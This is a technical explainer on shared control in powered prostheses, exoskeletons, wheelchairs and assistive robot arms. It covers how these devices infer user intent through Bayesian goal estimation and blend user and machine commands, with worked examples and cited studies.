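# Shared control in powered prostheses, exoskeletons, wheelchairs and assistive robots that must infer what the user wants

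## What the devices are and what it means to share control

In shared control, a person's input and a machine's own decisions together determine one movement. A person with an above-knee amputation climbs a stair by lifting the thigh, while motors in the artificial leg bend the knee and then push the body up. A person in a powered wheelchair pushes a joystick roughly toward a doorway, and the chair adjusts its heading to miss the frame. In both cases, the machine has to infer from its sensors what the person is trying to do.

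Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term "shared control" to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were developing control systems for robots in space. The engineers couldn't steer these robots directly because of signal delays and poor views of the scene, and no robot of the time could work reliably on its own. The term "shared autonomy" appeared some twenty years later with much the same meaning, and Hagenow and colleagues use the two interchangeably. Assistive robots are now the most common application in the research they surveyed.

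### The devices

A prosthesis replaces a missing limb, so it works in series with what remains. The user's thigh moves the artificial knee, which moves the artificial foot. Tucker, Olivier and colleagues (2015), in *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, contrast this with a device that works in parallel with a limb that is still there. An unpowered prosthetic leg cannot generate mechanical power, which matters most when users have to raise their body. A powered leg has a motor at the knee, the ankle or both, and can help its user climb stairs foot over foot. The user directly controls the hip and the residual limb, and uses them to control where the leg swings and how much weight it takes, but usually cannot directly control the angle of the motorised knee.

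*Upper limb prostheses* (Fricano, Viva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual prosthetic hand for people who have lost a hand below the elbow. Two electrodes in the socket touch the skin over the remaining forearm muscles. Tensing the muscles that once bent the wrist closes the hand, tensing the opposing muscles opens it, and a single motor moves all the fingers together. Newer hands drive the fingers separately, and some offer up to 24 grips, according to *Transfer of mode switching performance*. Their users still control little more than opening, closing and the choice of grip, and cannot bend one finger at will. Because most commercial hands provide no sense of touch, users picking up a cup have to watch it to know how well they are gripping it.

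Exoskeletons are motorised frames that a person straps on, and they act in parallel with the wearer's own limbs. (Some engineers reserve the word for machines that strengthen healthy people and call the medical ones orthoses, but common usage covers both.) To cross a room, a wearer with paralysed legs controls the trunk, the arms and often a pair of crutches, but has no direct control over the hips and knees. Exoskeletons vary widely in how much of the walking they do. The ABLE exoskeleton in *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* weighs 9.8 kg and has motors only at the knees, with hips that swing freely. The Atalante in *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* weighs 80 kg, has twelve actuators and walks without crutches. Other exoskeletons assist people who can still walk, by adding torque (turning force) at joints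 the wearer still controls.

A powered wheelchair needs only a direction and a speed, and a joystick supplies both. In open space, the driver has nearly complete direct control. Getting through a doorway is harder, especially for someone whose hand shakes or does not move. *Filling the Gap between Research and Market* describes a tube that the driver blows into and a joystick mode for people who cannot make steady movements, in which a few set actions trigger fixed speed commands. *An Innovative Device Based on Human-Machine Interface (HMI) for Powered Wheelchair Control* describes head and chin joysticks and control by brain signals. A person can drive with any of these, but fine corrections of heading become slow or impossible. "Smart" wheelchairs make those corrections using obstacle sensing and steering borrowed from mobile robots.

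People use wheelchair-mounted robot arms for tasks such as pouring cereal into a bowl. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Point and Go* that such an arm can have up to seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, while its user typically has an input device with two or three. The standard remedy is mode switching. In one mode the joystick might slide the gripper across a horizontal plane, in the next raise it and turn the wrist, and in others tilt the wrist or open and close the gripper. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* describes roughly this layout. The user can control every movement this way, but not all at once, so someone pouring cereal has to alternate between moving the box and tilting it, which a human arm and wrist can do together.

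### Few signals, many joints

These devices share a mismatch between the signals the user can send and the movements the machine has to make. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-jointed arm controlled with a two-axis joystick. Some people have less, perhaps one switch beside the head. With arm prostheses, the mismatch widens as more of the arm is lost, because there are more joints to control and fewer muscles to signal with. A person who loses the arm above the elbow needs an artificial elbow, wrist and hand, but typically has only the biceps and triceps left to signal with, as Fricano and colleagues note.

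Three sensors do most of the work in wearable devices:

- **Electromyography (EMG)** measures the electrical activity of muscles, usually through electrodes on the skin. Sweat, a shifted electrode, a tired muscle or a change of arm position can all alter the signal while the user's intention stays the same.
- **An inertial measurement unit (IMU)** is a small sensor of acceleration and rotation. On a thigh or a foot it gives the tilt of that segment and how fast it is turning.
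- **A load cell** measures force and, in the better versions, twisting moment. In the shank of a prosthetic leg it registers how much weight the user has put on the leg and in which direction that weight is trying to bend it.

Time also limits what the user can control directly. Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis*, use a leg controller that issues a new command every 10 milliseconds while the foot is in the air. They put that phase at 520 to 570 milliseconds for people walking at their own pace on unpowered prostheses, which means more than fifty commands to each joint in a single swing. Nobody could issue those by hand or by tensing a muscle, so the user can at most supply the intention, and the machine has to generate the individual commands.

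### Explicit signals and implicit evidence

An explicit intent signal is something the user does only to tell the machine what to do, such as pressing a button. The machine can also infer what the user wants from implicit evidence of intent, meaning the user's ordinary movement, force, muscle activity, gaze or surroundings.

*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of controlling a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. In one version, the diner opens their mouth to request the next bite. In another, the diner wears glasses with an IMU and a contact microphone, which detect head movement and the vibrations of chewing and talking. The robot holds the spoon back while the diner is busy and moves it forward when the chewing stops. Opening the mouth is a natural part of eating, but it counts as explicit input in the first version because the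 diner does it to signal the robot.

Explicit signals are hard to misinterpret. Tucker and colleagues call manual switching between activities nearly unambiguous, and they suppose that this is why several commercial leg devices rely on it. However, the user has to stop and think about the device whenever they want to change activity. Implicit evidence doesn't require the user's attention, but the device can misinterpret it, and the user often can't tell how the device has interpreted it until it moves.

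The ABLE exoskeleton can start a step on an explicit command, when a therapist presses a button on the lower back of the frame, or by inference, when the software detects from a change in the thigh's speed of rotation that the wearer wants to step. The ReWalk exoskeleton uses both kinds of input in sequence. *Comparison of the dynamics of exoskeletal-assisted and unassisted locomotion* describes how the wearer selects "Walk" on a wrist controller, hears a beep, then leans to the left, which takes the weight off the right leg and triggers the motors that swing it forward. The wrist command is explicit, but the lean is harder to classify. People shift their weight in ordinary walking, so a lean is fair evidence that a step is coming, but a wearer who has learned that leaning produces a step can also lean in order to get one. The two categories differ in the user's reason for acting, which a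 sensor cannot measure.

An EMG electrode can likewise pick up either explicit or implicit signals. The user of a many-fingered prosthetic hand may tense two opposing muscles at once, a co-contraction, to switch to the next grip. This signal is explicit because the contraction has no other purpose. *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) discusses an elbow exoskeleton whose controller reads the muscles already bending the wearer's arm and estimates the torque they produce. Here the signal is implicit because the wearer is just lifting something. Proportional control of a prosthetic hand, in which a stronger contraction gives a faster or firmer grip, is also explicit because the contraction serves only to drive the hand, though to the user it may feel more like using a muscle than operating a switch.

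### One step onto a stair

Tucker and colleagues divide the controller of a powered leg or exoskeleton into three levels, a scheme that Shim and colleagues still describe as conventional. The high level uses the available evidence to estimate what the user is doing, the middle level converts that estimate into a desired motion or torque, and the low level drives the motors.

Suppose someone with a powered prosthetic knee and ankle walks up to a staircase and places their intact foot on the first stair. The prosthetic foot is still on the floor and will land next on the second stair.

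The high level now has to recognize the change from level walking, because leg controllers commonly hold separate settings for each locomotion mode. In the leg that Shim and colleagues use, encoders measure joint angles and speeds, IMUs sit on the thigh socket, ankle and foot, and a load cell measures forces and moments along three axes. One simple rule is to switch to stair settings if the foot ends a step well above where it began. When applied to the prosthetic foot, this rule triggers only after the foot has landed on the stair, too late for the swing that needed those settings. Tucker and colleagues warn that such rules can lag by up to a full stride. Classifiers trained on recordings of people walking can use many signals at once and may detect the change sooner. EMG helps because a muscle's electrical activity precedes its force by tens of milliseconds. Every change of mode has a deadline,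 the "critical time", after which the leg can no longer switch properly. Missing it matters little between level ground and a gentle ramp, but can make the user lose their balance between level ground and stairs.

If the estimate is right and in time, the middle level works out what each joint should do from moment to moment. It most often does so with a finite-state machine, a program that splits the stride into phases and moves to the next when a sensor registers some event, such as the toe leaving the floor. In the air the foot has to clear the edge of the stair and land flat, so Shim and colleagues have the joints follow planned angles. On the ground the leg has to push, so they command torque instead. Many other legs use impedance control on the ground, which makes the motorised joint behave like a spring with a damper:

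τ = k(θ₀ − θ) − b·ω

τ is the torque, θ the joint's angle, ω its speed of rotation, and θ₀ the angle toward which the "spring" pulls. The software can change the stiffness k, the damping b and the resting angle θ₀ with each phase. When the foot meets the second stair, the load cell detects the user's weight, the software switches to its rules for standing, and the knee straightens and lifts the body.

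The low level compares the angle or torque set by the middle level with what the leg is producing, and adjusts the motor to reduce the difference. It has no information about stairs, so if it receives settings for level ground when the user is at a staircase, it will precisely carry out a level-ground step and send the toe toward the front of the stair. *A Survey of Teleceptive Sensing for Wearable Assistive Robotic Devices* makes the general point that an error in the top layer carries down to the joints and motors.

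The three levels are a design convention, and some recent controllers merge them. Shim and colleagues built a controller that replaces the upper two with neural networks, which convert sensor readings directly into torques and joint angles without identifying a locomotion mode. Its only binary decision is whether the leg is bearing weight.

### Three ways of dividing control

The user keeps acting throughout a movement on the stair. Their thigh carries the leg forward, they may have a hand on the rail, and they can slow down or step back. Designers can divide such a movement between person and machine by having them take turns, giving them different levels of control, or combining their commands.

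When control is divided by time, the user and the machine take turns. Engineers call this traded control when the machine takes over a whole sub-task. For example, the user steers a robot arm close to a cup, the arm grasps it, and the user takes the joystick back. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) also counts cases where a robot briefly takes full control because it has inferred the user's intention with confidence or because the user's command would lead somewhere unsafe. Since only one of the two is in charge at any moment, the handover is the delicate part.

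In division by level, the user chooses what to do and the machine works out how to do it. This approach descends from supervisory control, in which an operator sets goals for an automatic routine to carry out. Tucker and colleagues imagine a wearer who tells an exoskeleton to "sit down" without lining up exactly with the chair, and the device corrects the misalignment. A prosthetic hand can divide a grasp similarly. In an arrangement that Losey and colleagues describe, the user's EMG sets the grip while an automatic loop adjusts the force to keep the object from slipping, so the user and machine control different things at the same time. Farhadi and colleagues describe a closely related method that divides the task by direction of movement, so that the user positions a gripper and the robot turns it to suit the object.

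Blending combines the user's and the device's commands simultaneously in one movement. For example, a wheelchair user might push the joystick slightly to the left of a doorway. The wheelchair's software assigns that doorway a high probability of being the goal, computes a heading toward the middle of the opening, and steers somewhere between the two directions. An arbitration weight sets the machine's share. In an exoskeleton on a leg that still works, part of the blending is mechanical, because the torques from the muscles and the motor add up at the joint. Engineers call the device's fraction of the load the support ratio or assistance ratio.

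Many devices mix the three. A ReWalk wearer chooses the activity and leaves the pattern of the step to the machine, which is division by level. The wearer also starts each step with a lean and then waits for the motors to finish it, which is division by time. A wheelchair might blend its corrections with the driver's steering in open space and take over completely just short of a wall. A wrong inference during a takeover causes a movement the user did not start, while in a blend it may cause only a slight pull to one side, which the driver could blame on the floor or an unsteady hand.

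## Inferring the user's goal from ordinary input

A wheelchair that steers its driver toward one doorway rather than another needs an estimate of how likely each doorway is to be the goal. A robot arm that helps someone reach for a cup needs the same kind of estimate for each object the person might want. Designers often get these estimates by Bayesian inference, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. With the arm, for example, the user moves the gripper with a joystick, and the software infers from the joystick pushes which object the user wants.

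### The calculation

The software starts with a list of candidate goals, usually the objects within reach. Each goal has a prior, which is its probability before the user has done anything. The software also needs a user model, which gives the likelihood of any particular push if the user were heading for a given goal. When a push arrives, the software multiplies each goal's probability by the likelihood of that push under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After t pushes this comes to

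P(g | u₁…u_t) ∝ P(g) ∏ P(u_i | g)

Here g is a goal, u_i is the i-th push, and ∏ means multiplying together the likelihoods of all the pushes. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the rescaling supplies the missing constant. The software evaluates each likelihood at the gripper's position at the time of the push, because a leftward push may point toward the cup from one position and away from it from another. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, ran this calculation 50 times a second on a joystick-driven arm, and *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) still uses the same product.

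Most of the assumptions are in the user model, which usually treats the user as "noisily rational". This means that the worse an input is for the user's goal, the less likely the user is to choose it, but no input is impossible. A constant, β, sets how quickly the likelihood falls. If β is zero, every input is equally likely whatever the goal, so inputs carry no information about the goal. If β is large, the modeled user steers almost perfectly, so a small deviation from the best input for a goal makes that goal much less likely.

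The model also assumes that the user's errors are random and that the user and the software agree on what makes a good route. A rational user can break the first assumption if their hand always drifts to the left, and the second if they steer around a full glass that the software doesn't account for.

Speed, as well as direction, can indicate the user's goal. Javdani and colleagues noticed that people move quickly and steadily while far from an object, then slow down to line up the gripper when they get close. They built this into their model, so lingering near an object raises the estimated probability that it is the goal.

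### A cup and a phone

Suppose a cup and a phone are on a table, 40° apart as seen from the gripper, each with a prior probability of 0.5 of being the goal. Let the likelihood of a push be proportional to exp(β cos Δ), where β = 4 and Δ is the angle between the push and the straight line to the goal. The cosine is 1 for a push straight at the goal, 0 for one at right angles to that line and −1 for one directly away from the goal.

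The user pushes 10° to one side of the cup, on the side away from the phone. The push is therefore 10° off the cup and 50° off the phone:

- Cup: exp(4 cos 10°) ≈ 51.4
- Phone: exp(4 cos 50°) ≈ 13.1

The cup's probability is 51.4 / (51.4 + 13.1), or about 0.80. Each further push of the same kind multiplies the odds in the cup's favour by 3.9. After three independent pushes, the odds are about 61 to 1 and the probability is about 0.98.

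The inferred probability depends heavily on β. After a single push, the cup's probability is only 0.58 with β at 1, but 0.97 with β at 10. A designer can fit β to data, as *End-to-end Optimization* did when it calibrated its model on 1,968 cursor movements whose goals were already known. But a β fitted to people with steady hands will treat a push from an unsteady hand as stronger evidence of the user's goal than it is.

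No value of β helps much when the goals lie in almost the same direction. In an experiment by Javdani and colleagues, users steered a fork toward one of several bites of food on a plate. A comparison method that waited until it was confident about a single bite took 29.4 seconds on average to get there.

### Pushes that are not independent

The formula treats each joystick reading as new evidence. Software that reads the joystick 50 times a second takes ten readings in a fifth of a second, but a user who holds the stick still for that long has made only one decision. In the example, those ten readings would put the odds on the cup at more than 870,000 to 1, even if the push was a slip and the other nine readings only repeated it.

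Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, show that a constant input raises the software's confidence in a goal without limit. Users who change their minds must therefore put in as much effort as before to cancel the old evidence. Someone who has pushed toward a cup for a second has to push just as clearly toward a phone for another second to make the two goals equally likely again. Aronson and Short propose a forgetting factor, which gives old inputs less weight.

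Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, limit the damage by averaging the joystick input over one second and capping each goal's probability at 0.95. In the cup-and-phone example, the cap would hold the odds in favor of the cup at 19 to 1, and three clear pushes toward the phone would then make it the more likely goal.

*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) uses a model that allows for users changing their minds. Its software scores a fixed list of tasks against camera and robot sensor data, using a vision-language model (an AI system that processes both images and text). Between updates, it assumes a 0.90 chance that the user still wants the same task and a 0.025 chance of a switch to each of the others, so no task becomes so improbable that later evidence can't revive it. It also corrects the raw scores with a constant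 fitted on separate data, with the aim that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. These are sensible adjustments, but none of them models how one push depends on the one before.

### Pushes that respond to the machine

Javdani and colleagues assume that users steer as if the machine were not helping, and they infer the goal only from the user's joystick input. This avoids a feedback loop that can arise in methods that look only at the gripper's starting and current positions. If the machine has moved the gripper toward a cup, such a method treats that motion as evidence that the user wants the cup, which raises the cup's estimated probability and leads the machine to help more.

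However, the user's joystick input depends partly on what the machine has just done. Suppose the user wants the phone, but the arm is pulling toward the cup, and the user's and machine's commands count equally. To move the gripper toward the phone, the user has to push the joystick 40° past it. If a television remote lies in that direction, the formula gives the remote two and a half times as much support as the phone.

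People adjust their input to the assistance they receive. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), Aronson and Short had 24 people play a computer game in which they steered a spiked ball into drifting bubbles. They played with no help, with help that counted for half of the motion, and with the computer doing all the steering toward whichever bubbles it inferred they wanted. Players reported changing their strategy. Without help they tried things like moving along diagonals, while with partial help many of them aimed at a cluster of bubbles. Steering toward a cluster gives little evidence of which bubble the player wants, but the software treats it as evidence for particular ones. In a second study, in a public space, people used a robot to pick up a cup while its assistance pulled toward the wrong places. They succeeded, which was possible only by correcting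 for the pull.

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) models how users react to the robot's help by estimating, during the task, how far they are reasoning about the robot. It uses "level-k" models, in which a person at the lowest level ignores their partner, a person at the next level responds to a partner of that kind, and so on. The approach does not assume that users ignore the help, but it needs a believable account of how they think about it.

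### The goal that is not on the list

If the table also holds a spoon that isn't on the software's list, 10° to the side of the cup and away from the phone, a user who wants the spoon will push straight at it. That push is 10° from the cup and 50° from the phone, as before. The software therefore gives the cup the same probability as when the user wanted the cup, 0.80 after one push and 0.98 after three, even though the user now wants the spoon.

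The problem can occur even when the unlisted object isn't close by. A push 100° from the cup and 140° from the phone leads away from both. The cup's score drops from 51.4 to 0.50, but the phone's drops to 0.05, so rescaling gives the cup a probability of 0.91, which is higher than it got from a push that nearly pointed at it. The rescaled probabilities rank the listed goals against one another but don't measure whether any of them fits. Abandoning Bayes' rule doesn't solve this by itself. Farhadi and colleagues note that neural networks trained on examples of user behaviour also have difficulty with goals outside their training.

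Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, measured the effect of leaving the user's goal off the assistance software's list of possible goals. They asked 18 people to steer a seven-jointed robot arm to an object behind and between two others, and listed only those two. The task was easy without assistance. Assistance made it take significantly longer and raised average frustration on a seven-point scale from 1.61 to 5.28. Nobody preferred the assisted version. As the arm alternated between the two listed objects, one participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Belsare and colleagues had limited the machine's share of the command to 0.8, and they credit that limit with allowing users to force their way to the target at all.

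### Handing control back

An early reply was to have the software notice that none of its goals explained the input. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, did this by estimating β instead of fixing it. Leaving out a small correction term, their estimate for each goal is

β̂ = t·k / (2 × excess cost)

where t is the number of time steps so far and k the number of dimensions in the command. The excess cost is how much worse the user's path is than the best path to that goal, assuming the user takes the best route from here on. For a simple reach, the cost of a path is the gripper's distance from the goal, added up over every step. A user who is heading fairly directly for the cup builds up little excess cost, so β̂ for the cup is high. If β̂ is low for every goal, the software leaves the user in full control and can ask for demonstrations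 of the new task. Zurek and colleagues call this estimate situational confidence.

The method was first tested on a simulated arm following an ideal path to a goal that was not on the system's list. The ordinary Bayesian probability of one listed goal quickly went to 1, while situational confidence in every listed goal stayed low enough for the user to keep full control. Then 11 people drove the simulated arm by keyboard. On two unlisted tasks, a reach and a pour, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with standard assistance, which is designed as if the list were complete. They did about as well as with no assistance, as one would expect, since the method had stopped assisting. Users rated the method poorly on these tasks until it had learned from five demonstrations of each, after which it reduced their effort below that of unaided control.

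Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that their software could mistake an operator whose input is very noisy, but who is pursuing a listed goal, for someone pursuing a new one. This is a serious limitation for assistive devices, because the software would then withdraw help from the people with the least steady hands. The 11 users in that study came from a university campus, as did the participants in the studies by Belsare and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, so these studies provide little evidence of how often the mistake would happen.

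The spoon beside the cup is also a hard case for this method. A push 10° off the cup looks the same as one from a slightly unsteady person heading for the cup, so situational confidence in the cup stays high until the gripper is close enough for the directions to the two objects to diverge.

### Building the list from what the camera sees

It would be better if the robot's list of candidate goals already included the object the user wants, such as a spoon. To build the list, Belsare and colleagues put a depth camera on the arm's wrist. A ready-made object detector counts the objects in view, a clustering algorithm divides the camera's depth points into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a candidate goal. The method is "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no demonstrations or training for the particular scene, and it doesn't need to identify the objects.

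To choose among the candidates, the software gives each a score:

0.3 × (agreement between the push and the direction to the object) + 0.7 × exp(−distance)

The score is not Bayesian and does not depend on earlier input, so holding the joystick still cannot build up false confidence. However, an object close to the gripper gets a high score almost regardless of how the user pushes the joystick. The assistance with the incomplete list used the same rule, which helps explain why it kept returning to the two objects on either side of the target.

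When the camera supplied the list, the same 18 people reached the hidden object significantly faster and with less joystick input than with the incomplete list, and their average frustration was 2.11. On a simpler task, where the comparison software had a perfect list, the camera version's completion time was within 10.5% of that software's, and its joystick input was within 16.3%.

The system relies on the detector to count the objects correctly, and the experimenters still specified where users might put things down. The system also stops updating its list of objects when they get too close for the depth camera to measure reliably. If the detector has missed the spoon by then, the software will not add it during the final approach, when the user's pushes are most informative.

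GUIDER (Global User Intent Dual-phase Estimation for Robots), designed for an arm on a mobile base, also builds its own list of candidate goals. Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation*, call it "goal-free" because nobody supplies that list in advance. While the user drives the base, the software projects its current velocity 5, 10 and 30 seconds ahead and raises the scores of places on the map near the projected positions. Once the robot has arrived, the software scores objects instead. An object's starting score depends on how visually prominent it is, whether it fits the gripper's 85-millimetre opening, and how close it is to the centre of the camera's view.

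An object's score grows while the gripper is close and approaching, and decays otherwise. With the published constants, which Contreras and colleagues tuned by hand, a slowly approaching gripper has to come within about 22 centimetres before the score starts to grow. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all fall when the user isn't heading for any of the objects. The software also limits how fast a score can drop, so a brief wobble of the hand doesn't change the prediction.

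Contreras and colleagues compared GUIDER with other methods on 25 simulated trials by five people. In one task, the experimenters told participants to try to grasp a coffee can that was too wide for the gripper, then redirected them to a piece of fruit. GUIDER's prediction settled on the fruit a median of 23.6 seconds before the grasp, compared with 7.8 seconds for a method that predicts from the arm's motion. GUIDER was earlier because it checks whether each object fits the gripper. That check is useful, but it measures what the arm can do rather than what the user wants, which may be an object the arm can't grasp, as when participants were first told to grasp the can.

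Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) tested the object-scoring part of *GUIDER* on recordings from a real robot arm. One operator, watching through cameras, carried out 20 steps in scenarios that included making tea and fetching medicine. GUIDER's first lasting correct prediction came after 3.7 seconds on average, 49.6 seconds before the operator tried to grasp the object. From then on, the prediction was correct 96.4% of the time.

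Those 49.6 seconds look long partly because the operator was slow, taking between 23 and 96 seconds to attempt a grasp. The operator also held the arm still for 10 seconds before each step while the system took in the scene, and processing the images took almost 5 seconds each time. Small, similar objects were the hardest to identify as targets. With one tea bag, GUIDER had the right target from the start, then lost it for about a third of the remaining time. The software gave no help while the operator was driving, so the recordings don't include any pushes made in reaction to help and can't be used to judge how well the predictions would hold up once the arm began to act on them.

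### Goals that change during the task

Even a complete list of objects may not cover all of the user's possible goals. A user holding a sponge might want to wipe a plate with it or put it down, and once the oven is open, the next goal may be to put food inside. Fu and colleagues handle this with a particle filter, which keeps a set of weighted guesses and replaces them as the situation changes. Each guess combines an action and an object, such as "open the oven".

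A large language model generates the guesses from a written description of the scene and a record of goals the user has already completed or rejected. The software samples many suggestions from the model in parallel, groups those that mean the same thing, and stops once at least 95% of the suggestions belong to groups with more than one member. It initially gives more weight to goals that the model suggested more often. These weights act as a common-sense prior, though they reflect what people usually do in kitchens rather than this user's habits.

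The update then has the same form as in the cup-and-phone example, where the likelihood rises exponentially with the cosine of an angle. Here, the angle is between the user's push and the motion the robot would make for each goal, which for an oven door might be an arc rather than a straight line to the handle. If the push is more than 90° from the robot's motion for every goal, the software selects none of them, leaves the user in control and passes the mismatch to the language model for its next suggestions. This check would catch the push away from both cup and phone but not the push toward the unlisted spoon, so the software could infer the spoon as the goal only if the language model had suggested it.

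Fu and colleagues had 12 people use the system on tabletop tasks, with markers on the objects so that recognition errors would not affect the comparison. Success rates and completion times were similar to those for driving the arm unaided, but users spent less time working the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred the system to the alternatives. One alternative, CASPER, also used an AI model to guess the user's goal, but took over the whole action once the user had confirmed the guess. Users complained that its wrong predictions kept interrupting them. In a scene where the new system had no stored skills, users had to do everything themselves the first time. The software learned from those movements, and by the third attempt every user completed the tasks.

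## Combining the user's command with the machine's

Once the software has estimated the user's goal, it has to decide how far to act on that estimate while the user is still steering. The simplest rule, which *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) still describes as the usual starting point, is the linear blend:

output = α·machine + (1 − α)·user

The two commands are usually velocities, and α is the arbitration weight. Suppose the user's command is to move a robot arm left at 8 centimetres per second, and the machine's is to move it forward at the same speed. With α at 0.25, the arm moves left at 6 centimetres per second and forward at 2.

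Designs differ in which parts of the command they blend. The robot arm in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) blends only the direction of movement. The joystick sets the speed, so the arm stops when the user lets go. Some commands, such as opening and closing a gripper, can't be sensibly averaged, and Fu and colleagues leave those entirely to the user.

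### Letting confidence set the weight

In the policy blending that Dragan and Srinivasa proposed in 2013, α rises with the software's confidence in the goal it has inferred. Javdani and colleagues give the confidence measure from those experiments:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

d is the distance to the nearest target, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 at 30 centimetres from a cup and 0.75 at 10 centimetres. The user therefore controls most of the movement early on, when the machine could easily be wrong, and gets the most help with the final alignment.

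Dragan and Srinivasa also showed that several older methods are blends with particular rules for α. In an automatic takeover, for example, α jumps from 0 to 1 when confidence crosses a threshold. Collier and colleagues report that Dragan and Srinivasa's user study suggested that how aggressively people want the machine to help depends on how accurate its predictions are and how hard the task seems.

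Some recent systems are much more cautious. Fu and colleagues keep α at 0 until one goal's probability passes 0.8, and then raise α only to 0.1 so that the user can always overpower the machine.

### Two safe commands and a collision

Suppose a wheelchair is approaching a post. The driver steers 30° to the left of it and the machine's planner steers 30° to the right, and either heading would clear it. Setting α to 0.5 averages the two commands, so their sideways parts cancel and the chair drives straight at the post at 87% of its commanded speed.

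If the chair hits the post whenever its heading is within 15° of the post's direction, every α between about 0.27 and 0.73 causes a collision. Knowing the goal doesn't help, because both routes lead to the same doorway. If α rises with the software's confidence about where the driver wants to go, an increase in confidence may take α through this range.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, uses a case like this to argue that no choice of weights is satisfactory. Weighting the two commands about equally is unsafe, a high α overrides a driver who had chosen a good route, and a low α leaves the driver without help. Fu and colleagues' weight of 0.1 would steer the chair about 25° to the left, past the post, which is safe only because the driver's own command was safe.

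A real controller recalculates many times a second, so the crash is not inevitable. The driver may steer harder, or the planner may switch to the left-hand route once the chair has drifted that way. But the blending step does not check the combined command for collisions before sending it to the motors.

Designers can add a collision guard, which ignores unsafe commands from the user. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes how such a guard can go wrong. A robot is behind a crowd waiting for a lift. Its operator hears that the lift is coming, knows that the crowd is about to clear and steers straight ahead. The guard detects only the people in the way, so it overrides the operator and sends the robot to the edge of the corridor. In heavy traffic, a guarded blend may not move at all, because its planner never finds a route that it classifies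 as safe enough.

### Choosing among several routes

Trautman proposes keeping several possible routes in play and choosing the user's and the machine's together. Leaving out the people nearby, whose movements the full version also predicts, each pair of routes gets a score:

score(h, r) = P(h) · P(r) · exp(−(h − r)² / 2γ)

P(h) is the probability that the user intends route h. P(r) is high if the machine's route r is safe and efficient, and close to zero if it hits something. The last factor is higher when h and r agree more closely, and a larger γ reduces the penalty for disagreement. The software finds the pair of routes with the highest score and follows r from that pair.

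In the post example, each route can be treated as a single heading. Suppose the planner gives the right-hand route a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, and γ is 400 square degrees. If the driver is known with certainty to be steering 30° left, the left-hand route scores 0.4 and the right-hand route scores 0.6 × exp(−4.5), or about 0.007. The chair goes left, although the planner gave the right-hand route a slightly higher probability. If the driver steers only 5° left, which would hit the post, the left-hand route scores 0.18 and the right-hand route 0.13, so the chair still takes the left-hand route and clears the post.

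The linear blend is a special case of this method. If the user has only one possible route and the machine's preferences form a single bell curve with variance σ², the highest-scoring r is a weighted average of the two commands, with

α = γ / (γ + σ²)

The machine's share is therefore large when its planner has little room to deviate, as in a narrow gap. When the planner has two good routes, representing both with one bell curve discards the one the driver wanted. Trautman proves that blending is then generally not the best choice for safety, efficiency and agreement combined. The proof assumes that the probabilities are right and that a designer should maximize this combined score, so it doesn't show how often real blends fail. The 2015 paper includes no experiments, and the lift and traffic cases are thought experiments.

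Trautman also objects that policy blending uses the same evidence twice. The software infers a goal from the user's push, plans a movement toward that goal, and then averages the plan with the push. This would be a mistake if the blend were meant to estimate what the user wants, but a designer may instead include the push in the average to guarantee the user some direct control.

### What can be said for blending

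Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues compared the two methods directly in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces* and judged them similar overall. They analysed data from ten able-bodied people who drove a simulated wheelchair. In the blended version, α rose as the chair got closer to obstacles. With a sip-and-puff switch, drivers averaged 29 collisions without help, 9.4 with blending and 5.4 with the joint method. With switches around the head, the averages were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2, so blending did slightly better.

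The planner in that experiment always aimed for a point one metre away in the direction the driver had indicated. It would seldom have chosen the opposite side of an obstacle from the driver, so the post problem may have been rare. The joint method's remaining collisions also show that its safety is limited by its planner, whose map was too coarse for the tightest gaps.

Blending also needs almost no computation, works with any planner, and lets the designer limit the machine's share by capping α. Trautman's own analysis supports blending where the user and the planner are likely to choose the same route.

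### Acting before the goal is clear

Another weakness of confidence-based blending is that it withholds help while the goal is uncertain. In the feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, the blending method gave no help 69% of the time because its confidence about which bite the user wanted was too low. The hardest part of the task, turning the fork to point downward, came at the start, so users had to do it themselves even though every bite required it.

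Javdani and colleagues instead treat the goal as a hidden fact about the world and choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

expected cost(a) = Σ P(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

P(g) is the current probability of goal g, given by the Bayesian updating described earlier. Q_g is the total cost of reaching g if the robot is now at x, the user's command is u and the machine adds action a. The sum is over every goal on the list.

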